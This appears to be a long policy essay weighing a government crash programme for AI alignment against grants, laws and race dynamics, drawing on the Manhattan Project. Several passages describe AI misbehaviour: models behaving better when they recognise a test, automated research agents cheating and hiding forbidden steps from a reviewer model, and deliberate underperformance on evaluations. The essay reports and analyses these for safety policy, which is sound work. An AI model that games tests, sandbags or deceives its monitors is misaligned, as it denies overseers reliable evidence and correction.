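A state can require a company to open its models to inspection rather than rely on voluntary agreements. The think tank CNAS (2025) predicted that voluntary agreements to share information with the US government would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose from openness. OpenAI's restrictions on its embedded assessors, under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, fit that prediction.

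But a government can have this power without running a research programme. It can pass a law that gives inspectors access, as governments do for banks, and send in a few hundred people. Without such a law, even a large programme would have to negotiate for access like everyone else.

The state may be harder to replace for security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights without government help. Any programme that held frontier models would need that protection. However, a government could also help companies protect their own models, and most safety methods are worth sharing.

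Moving the most dangerous research into government would also change who decides what risks to take. War on the Rocks compares the heads of the leading AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and says that both arrangements give individuals too much responsibility. Hammond's plan would take some of that power from the companies, but it would give it to another individual, the project's director, unless Congress or somebody else could overrule the director's decisions.

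### Is it worth the cost?

The last part of the case compares the programme's cost with the value of the lives it might save. If a government values each life at $10 million and counts only the 340 million people in the United States, their deaths would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A $24 billion programme would then be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by about one in 140,000, or 0.0007 percentage points. Counting people in other countries or future generations would make the required reduction even smaller.

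Since nobody can measure a change in risk that small, the calculation can't show that a given programme would achieve it. The same numbers would justify almost any project that claimed to reduce the risk. And if Hammond's early training runs had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, that added risk would outweigh a one in 140,000 reduction in risk. So the size of the possible loss is a good reason to spend money on safety, but not to choose this plan over a safer or cheaper one.

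The cheaper options look even better if Owen Cotton-Barratt was right that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort. On that assumption, going from $30 million to $300 million helps as much as going from $3 billion to $30 billion. The second increase may still be worth paying for when human survival is at stake, but a government should secure the first before debating the second.

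A politician who doubts that AI could kill everyone can still have reasons to spend some money on AI safety. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares scenarios in which AI risks do more or less harm to a country, and explores how even modest advantages in resilience could add up over time. This supports preparing for accidents as well as research to prevent them, but it doesn't require a crash programme.

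### Grants and laws instead

Britain is trying a more modest approach. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million for research in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The scheme also offers compute and advice from the institute's scientists. If the scheme spent all £27 million on those 60 projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each. That could pay for a small team for a few years, but not for the large transparent model that Hammond's argument calls for.

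In the United States, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress prefer a collection of smaller measures. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, deals mainly with the risk that AI will automate AI research. Each measure must be cheap or clearly useful even if that risk turns out to be small, and must not create a regulator that is likely to be misused. The proposals include developing ways for countries that distrust each other to verify agreements and giving the government a clearer view of what companies are doing. Congress also has bills to consider, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the 15-page bill, which is aimed at models that escape their developers' control.

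Grants and laws could achieve most of what Hammond wanted. A law could make companies disclose their plans, accept outside tests and let scientists examine their models. Grants could pay for much of the research, and the government could buy computers for its own departments through ordinary procurement. Only the very large experiments and the secure data centres to run them in clearly need a bigger programme.

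Laws have a weakness too, because Congress can't require companies to pass a test that nobody has invented. It could order them to prove that a model is safe, but officials would have no reliable way to judge the proof. Regulation therefore depends on some of the same research as a safety programme, and somebody has to pay for that research first.

### Doubts among people who want more money

Some supporters of public funding for alignment worry about the effects of large amounts of it. Researchers might choose questions that officials like. The Future of Humanity Institute did this to some extent when it took on EU and insurance-industry projects for the money, and researchers who all depended on one agency would find it harder to refuse such projects. An agency that must report progress every year will also tend to favour work with measurable results, even if work on the important problems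 doesn't produce any yet.

Large funding can also commit a field to one approach too early. The New Lines Institute (2026) considers the most versatile current AI systems too unreliable for the most sensitive uses, so it wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI. This approach combines machine learning with explicit logical rules. The institute may be right, but spending $300 million a year would make researchers, laboratories and contractors dependent on the approach and give them reasons to defend it even if the results were poor.

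General Groves avoided this problem by paying for several ways of making bomb fuel at once, and Rosenblatt wants to fund alignment ideas in the same way. Groves could tell which processes worked by measuring how much fuel each produced. An official with twenty alignment projects would find it much harder to decide which to stop.

Money and prestige would also attract people who care more about them than about the problem. Bostrom had already warned about researchers who relabel their existing work as safety research. Some supporters of alignment research argue that private donors already struggle to find good projects, so more money would mostly pay for worse ones. Others reply that a government could consider projects that no donor can afford, including some that would cost more than $1 billion. Both could be right if good small projects are scarce for lack of people and large ones for lack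 of money.

Hammond saw that the project could duplicate the work of independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, or push them aside, so he wanted them to have a large say in its priorities, or even to run it. That would give people who know the subject control of the money, but it would also make it harder for anyone who thinks those groups are wrong to get funding.

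## Is alignment a problem that a crash programme can solve?

Whether a crash programme could solve alignment depends on how well alignment researchers know what they need to produce. The leaders of the Manhattan Project knew they needed bomb fuel and roughly how much, so they could choose between methods of making it. In November 1942 they cancelled the gas centrifuge, which had received much of the early money for enriching uranium, because its parts kept breaking in trial runs while a rival method was already producing small samples.

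### What physicists knew by 1942

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that the split, which Frisch named fission, released an enormous amount of energy. It also released more neutrons, which could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Such a reaction could supply power or, if uncontrolled, cause a huge explosion.

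By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a rare form that makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb would need a critical mass of it, enough to keep a chain reaction going. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote that a "super-bomb" would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They thought the critical mass might be as little as 0.6 kilograms. This was far too low (a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms), but *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the guess behind it was not unreasonable at the time.

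Later estimates were still rough. In July 1941 a British committee put the critical mass at 10 kilograms and thought a bomb could be ready in about two years. In November an American committee under Arthur Compton gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms and put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50 million to $100 million, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

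A range that wide was still useful to planners, because a government could produce even the pessimistic amount. Early designs called for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge to separate 100 grams a day. At that rate, 2 kilograms would take 20 days and 100 kilograms 1,000 days, or 2.7 years.

Small groups did much of this early work. According to the Department of Energy's longer history of the project, most American research on isotope separation and chain reactions in 1939 and 1940 was done in university laboratories, mainly with money from private foundations. The government's first contribution was $6,000, in February 1940. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, ordered three reviews of the research in 1941, and the first two disappointed him because the reviewers could not promise a weapon soon. Work on the bomb therefore began under something like the academic arrangement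 and became a crash programme once the estimates were good enough.

On 23 May 1942 Bush's advisers were considering four ways to make bomb fuel: enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, with electromagnets or in centrifuges, or making a new element, plutonium, in a reactor. Nobody could tell which was best, so the advisers recommended pushing all four towards production at once. The project's leaders later cancelled the centrifuge and decided to take the other three straight to full-scale plants. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium, although DuPont doubted that anyone could mass-produce it by 1945. The next day in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction, at a power of half a watt.

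The physicists also made a serious mistake. They planned to set off a plutonium bomb with a gun design, which fires one piece of plutonium into another. The gun seemed so simple and practical that they gave low priority to studying implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it becomes critical, as the Department of Energy explains. But plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and would have made the gun-type bomb fizzle, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *“Fat Man” Atomic Bomb*. In July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos to concentrate on implosion, as F. G. Gosling describes in *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*. So a crash programme can survive a large gap in its theory, at least if its scientists discover the gap in the laboratory.

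### How alignment compares

The bomb project had four advantages. Physicists knew the theory in outline, everyone agreed on what would count as success, thousands of people could work on separate parts, and experiments could settle whether the parts worked. Researchers disagree about how many of these advantages alignment has.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved research problem. An older forum post, *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagines a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. Its author doubts that even 40 well-funded top scientists could solve alignment within a few years, because they would have no roadmap and would not agree on what the problem was. One reader replied that physicists needed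 to find only two numbers, the critical mass and the rate of separation, to work out how long a uranium bomb would take. That simplifies the history, but nobody has reduced alignment to a short list of missing numbers.

Other researchers treat alignment largely as engineering. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that standard public tests already measure many failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth). For these failures, they think the bottleneck is the time it takes people to propose a fix, run the experiment and check that the fix works elsewhere. There is some evidence that this approach produces results. When Anthropic investigated its models' security incidents, it found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and suggested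 that changes in training were the reason.

Both views could be right, because the engineers are mostly describing existing models, while the sceptics are mostly worried about one that hasn't been built. They disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will keep working as models become more capable than the people checking them. If so, alignment may already be ready for large-scale funding, but if not, a crash programme could perfect methods that fail on the more capable models, where they are most needed.

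A safety programme would also have trouble choosing a goal. A model could meet a clear target, such as cutting deception on a particular benchmark by 90 per cent, and still be dangerous. People want superintelligence to be safe, but no engineer could tell when that goal had been met.

Some alignment work is easy to divide among many people. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a future system. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, so a manager can hand out hundreds of them. Fuzzy tasks depend on judgement, and experts may disagree about the answers. Some theorists think that people doing fuzzy tasks barely add to one another's progress, since each talented newcomer tends to start a new line of research instead of finishing someone else's. If they are right, quadrupling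 the number of researchers would produce more ideas but would not finish the job four times as fast.

### Why there is no Trinity test

The Manhattan Project tested implosion at Trinity in July 1945. The National WWII Museum stresses how different this technology was from the gun method in the uranium bomb. The United States used the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test because its scientists trusted the theory. So for each design, they had either a theory they could rely on or a decisive test.

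A bomb works the same way whether or not anybody is testing it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Researchers can easily give a test away. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an automated researcher that saves a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the name.

Good behaviour may also disappear as a model becomes more capable. Testing a model that cannot break out of a sealed computer does not show what it would do if it could. The only conclusive experiment would be to give a superintelligence the power to do great harm and see whether it did any, and if it did, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

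Existing tests miss a lot. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its security incidents revealed. It has since added a task with no permitted solution, so a model must either give up or break the rules. Engineers normally improve their tests this way after a failure, and it works as long as the failures are survivable.

Without a decisive test, researchers have to combine many pieces of indirect evidence, which may share the same flaw. Suppose, as an illustration, that they start with even odds that a model is safe, and that each of ten papers doubles those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 and the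 risk at about 33 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of error because each paper could be sound on its own.

In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Being wrong for decades did them little harm. People who were wrong about whether a superintelligence was safe might use it before anybody found the mistake.

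The engineers' best reply is that developers can move in small steps. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures may be limited, and developers can learn from them before building the next one. This approach makes sense if the most dangerous kind of failure gives some warning while it can still be contained.

### When a large project can help

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) examine how anyone could tell that AGI itself was one large project away. They use the term "surface area" for how easily people can divide a problem and work on its parts at the same time. They note that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to buy. Once researchers have a list of engineering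 problems to work through, the field is on what they call a runway, and government funding can greatly speed up the work.

They suggest six signs that a field has reached this point, and admit that the signs are rough. They wrote them for AGI, but the same signs can be applied to alignment:

| Sign that a large project could succeed | Alignment of present models | Alignment of superintelligence |
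|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems that together solve the whole | Partial: many known failures | No agreed list |
| A known relation between resources and results | Rough, for some failures | Unknown |
| Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insight | Often | Disputed |
| Several approaches that teams can pursue at once | Yes | Yes, but nobody can rank them reliably |
| Fast feedback | Hours for small models, longer for agents | No safe direct feedback |
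| Informed people act as if more money would help | Companies already pay for it | Funders disagree |

Several of the signs are at least partly present for current models, but the only clear one for superintelligence is that there are many ideas to try. Levin and Maas also allow that a problem may have no runway, with one final insight suddenly making the solution possible. If alignment is like that, a large budget would help only by increasing the number of people who might have the insight.

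Private investment in AI suggests that a crash programme to build AGI would be ready to start well before one to align it. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that AGI was probably not yet on the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured billions of dollars a year. They estimated that a modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was beyond the private sector. By 2024 US private investment in AI had passed that amount. Investors can be wrong about how close AGI is. Levin and Maas think the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993 because it had misjudged how close the goal was.

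### Apollo, genes, cancer and logic machines

Other large programmes also did best when the basic science came first. When President Kennedy proposed in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, engineers already had rockets and understood the physics of the journey. NASA tested its equipment in stages. After a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and the landing took place in July 1969. Apollo could recover from a fatal mistake, but no one can promise that recovery would be possible after a fatal mistake with superintelligence.

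Biologists knew how to read DNA before the Human Genome Project began in 1990, but the process was slow and expensive. The project divided the genome among laboratories, which could check one another's results. It took 13 years and the equivalent of about $400 million a year, a small fraction of what the bomb or Apollo cost. It produced a nearly complete sequence, but many of the treatments people had hoped for came much later or not at all. An AI safety programme that aimed at benchmarks might likewise reach its stated goal without delivering what the public wanted from it.

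In January 1971 President Nixon asked for the kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. But biologists did not yet understand what makes a cell cancerous, and cancer turned out to be many diseases. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991 and then fell by about a third over the next three decades, partly because people smoked less. The money paid for much of the basic biology behind later treatments. The campaign is probably the best precedent for spending heavily on alignment without a roadmap, but it supports funding research over decades rather than racing to a deadline.

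Japan's Fifth Generation project shows how a programme can fail by choosing its method too early. In 1982 the trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason with logical rules on many processors at once. Its engineers built such machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted them. Modern AI came from neural networks instead. An alignment programme would have even more reason than the Manhattan Project did to fund several methods at once.

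These cases are too few and too famous to prove a rule, but aligning superintelligence today looks more like curing cancer in 1971 than reaching the Moon in 1961.

### The part that more people cannot speed up

Even a well-understood problem may contain steps that have to happen in order. The following numbers are invented, and assume that people can share out the rest of the work perfectly. Suppose that solving alignment would take the present workforce 30 years, and that 30 per cent of the work is sequential. That makes 9 years of sequential work and 21 years of work that people can divide:

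- With 10 times the workforce, the divisible part takes 2.1 years, and the whole task takes about 11 years.
- With 1,000 times the workforce, the divisible part takes about a week, and the whole task still takes about 9 years.

The first tenfold increase saves almost 19 years, but the next hundredfold increase saves only about two more. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much faster a program can run on more processors.

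The result depends heavily on how much of the work must be done in sequence, which nobody knows. If that share is 10 per cent, a tenfold workforce takes 5.7 years and a thousandfold one takes 3. If it is 60 per cent, both take 18 years or more.

This doesn't always favour the smaller programme. If superintelligence were ten years away, the programme with ten times the workforce would finish a year late and the one with 1,000 times would finish a year early, and finishing those two years sooner could justify almost any expense. If superintelligence were five years away, both would finish too late, and money would help only if it shortened the sequential steps or delayed superintelligence.

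### Can AI do the research?

AI systems that do research might change this calculation, because they could work faster as well as in greater numbers. If they did every step five times as fast, the 11-year programme would take just over two years. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one problem, working out how to supervise a stronger model with a weaker one.

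Anthropic followed this in August with the broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel. Each of the five read the survey and the others' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model. Each agent could repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

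The score measured how far the method moved the model from its original result towards a perfect one, so a rise from 40 to 70 on a 100-point test would count as half. Each failure had three to five tests, and the combined score was zero unless the model improved on all of them. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one test hidden from the agents.

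According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. They also improved results on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it first looks. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers only 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over six people's ideas, and Anthropic also says that the agents' best method beat the best human one by 20 per cent. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that the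 comparison is not direct.

In a test closer to what a company might one day depend on, they also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, while the version that Anthropic released, after full alignment training, had closed 72 per cent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the model's score on Petri, the automated auditing tool that produced these numbers. The result also covers only ten known failures, not alignment as a whole.

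This is good evidence that machines can speed up the crisp part of alignment. It is much weaker evidence about the fuzzy part, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had tests. They warn that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which would leave an automated researcher with no score to improve. The agents also relied heavily on existing ideas. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used versions of one published technique. If alignment still needs a new theory, hundreds of variations on old methods may not provide it.

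Chen and colleagues found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and excluded those attempts from the reported results. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that most of the cheating was caught, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, though a more capable model might not.

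Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could mislead people even if no agent cheats on purpose. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. The agents' mistakes may also be unlike human ones, and a reviewer with thousands of papers to read will miss more of them. Joe Carlsmith also thinks alignment research may be hard to automate because it is hard to evaluate. Researchers are looking for ways to break hard judgements into parts that people can check, but Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods cannot properly recombine pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

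Faster agents can't shorten every experiment either. Chen and colleagues could test a method in half an hour because their models were small and the failures appeared quickly. Some dangerous behaviour may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers will need many such runs to study it. Alignment research could then fall behind work on making AI more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

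Automation also changes what a crash programme would need to buy. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. The Manhattan Project had 130,000 workers at its peak. Running that many agents all year would cost about $4.6 billion, not counting the computers for their experiments. If agents can do the research at that price, a government has much less reason to gather thousands of people in one place.

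The researcher David Demitri Africa draws a similar conclusion for the whole field. He argues that as research becomes cheaper to carry out, senior people with good judgement about what to work on become more valuable, and that funders should pay for them and their tools instead of for staff to run experiments. The study by Chen and colleagues only partly supports his argument, since agents that started from an expert's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, and a government would still need people who could do that well.

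## Would a state programme turn into a race to build the technology?

Under Samuel Hammond's plan for a safety programme, the government would train models more powerful than any company could afford, to find out what was wrong with them. A government that owned such models might decide to use them. It might also act out of fear of a rival, as the United States did in 1942, and end up building the technology it feared. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from having the only atomic bomb, but the project didn't finish its own bomb until after his death.

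### How fear of Germany built the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on fission. A group in Paris refused, but by 1940 American physicists were holding back some results, including a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans decided against graphite and relied on scarce heavy water, so Szilard's secrecy may have slowed them. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, wrote a case study of his campaign to see whether people can reduce a technological risk years in advance.

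Szilard also wanted America to move faster. He drafted the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be building one. Towards the end of his life, Einstein called signing the letter his biggest regret, according to War on the Rocks.

German scientists had discovered fission, so the Allies had no obvious reason to think Germany would fall behind. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that fear of even a temporary German monopoly drove the Manhattan Project's scientists, above all the Jewish refugees. But Germany considered a crash programme and decided against it in June 1942. Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious bomb programme during the war either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have freed vast resources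 for other war work. The Soviet Union would also have taken longer to build a bomb without American secrets to steal.

In 1942 nobody in Chicago knew what Hitler's ministers had decided, and the Allies could have lost the war if they had underestimated the German bomb programme. American planners also overestimated a rival in the late 1950s, when they hurried to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, the US learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles.

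The Manhattan Project's course after 1942 is harder to defend. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work at Los Alamos continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team there, had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler. He later recalled hearing General Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned at the end of the year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he left. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

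Hardly any of Rotblat's colleagues followed him in leaving the Manhattan Project. He wrote that the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

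The Trinity test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. In a petition dated the next day, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Groves held the petition until 1 August, and Truman probably did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed such dissent.

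People still disagree about whether the bomb shortened the war, and those who think it did will not regard its completion as a failure. But the scientists who had started work to deter Germany had no say in the bomb's purpose after Germany surrendered. Someone who joins a state programme to make AI safe could likewise have no say if the programme's purpose changes.

### Calls for a race to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a development programme in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him shortly before, allegedly for leaking information, after he criticised its security in a memo. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, summarises his argument. He argues that AI models have improved steadily as developers used more compute, and that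 at this rate superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Before then, he predicts, AI systems will take over AI research, with millions of copies working at computer speed. He predicts that a frightening demonstration or attack will then alert the security agencies, and that officials will consider measures that seem outrageous today, up to nationalising the research.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to win this race. He thought a comfortable lead would also make them safer, because they could use some of the extra time to try to solve alignment.

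In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, which would have strengthened the leading developers rather than replaced them.

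Sources disagree about whether China is in the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the claim that it is racing partly to companies that benefit from that claim. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Harris and Harris, however, point to Chinese plans to spend about $250 billion on infrastructure, adjusted for local prices. The National Interest (2025) argues that China, not the United States, is applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project to AI.

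Spending on data centres doesn't show whether a country is racing to build the technology, since it needs them for ordinary AI products too. The history of 1942 suggests that the United States should find out what China is doing before it pays for a race, and keep checking afterwards. That may be difficult because a developer can deliberately make its model do badly on tests, as Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

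### How a race makes everyone less careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how a race affects safety. Their model has five rules:

- Each of n teams has a level of capability, c, somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses how careful to be. Its safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
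- The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, because precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

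Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, have chosen the same level of safety, s, and neither knows how capable it is. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2 on average. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e), which is one-half. Both teams therefore take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

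Both teams would do better if both took full precautions, since each would score one-half instead of the one-quarter it averages in this outcome. But if one team took full precautions, the other could gain by being slightly less careful.

With n teams, the incentives balance at s = µ/(en). If µ = e, five teams each take a fifth of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Precautions fall as teams are added because each team wins less often and is therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while taking fewer precautions improves its chances of winning as much as before.

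More information can also make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting its precautions, since it will probably not win. A stronger team expects this and cuts its own. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can work out how many precautions it can take without being overtaken. With e = 1, it takes precautions equal to its lead. The capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, which are a third apart on average, so the average safety level is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

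The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is less likely with fewer teams and less enmity between them. A national project that merged America's AI companies would reduce the number of teams, but it would probably alarm China. Suppose it turned five teams with an enmity of 0.5 into two with an enmity of 1. The chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 50 per cent if the teams knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, but stay at about 67 per cent if they knew everyone's. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that merging the companies would achieve little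 if it made the two countries much more hostile to each other.

In the model, a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions, which gives Aschenbrenner some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race game and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, which also supports him. But players who were behind had stronger reasons to take risks, and an American lead would put China in that position.

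Newer models give different results on the effect of information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The results differ at least partly because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, whereas the firms in the newer one can respond to each other. A firm that can see its rival slowing down has a reason to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of two governments that might negotiate, which is a reason to let them inspect each other's work.

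The 2013 model also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to work slowly, so in the model a team with no rivals takes every precaution and runs no risk. But researchers in a national project without rivals would still not know how to align a superintelligence.

### What rivals might do

A rival can also attack the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI argued that other states would try to stop America from building a superintelligence. They could start by spying, then ruin a training run with cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. A Manhattan Project for AI would be an obvious target because its computers would be so large. Two months earlier, according to Transformer, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling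 President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the threat of sabotage might keep the peace, much as the threat of retaliation has between nuclear powers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher point out that the balance would be delicate, because security would have to be good enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to follow each other's progress and interfere with it. Governments can probably watch each other now, since the largest training runs use many thousands of chips, but they would be unsure about smaller or better-hidden runs.

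Delay in detecting a rival's progress is another problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose new capabilities others can see only after a lag. If governments face the same lag, a threat to stop a rival at a dangerous point may come too late, and each side will be tempted to attack early in case the other has made advances it can't yet see.

Harris and Harris want an American project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start. If China reasoned the same way, the two countries would attack each other's data centres before either had a superintelligence. These attacks could slow AI development, which some people would welcome, but they would be a violent way to do it.

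In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing contradicts itself. The main reason to race, they say, is the belief that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power. But if that is true, a rival would have a strong reason to go to war to prevent it, and losing control of a system that powerful would be catastrophic. They think each country would do best if neither built it, as long as each could trust the other to stop. The remaining problem is building that trust, which is easier than persuading a country to give up something it wants. The argument is weaker against someone who expects AGI to give a useful but limited advantage, though that person also has less need of a Manhattan Project.

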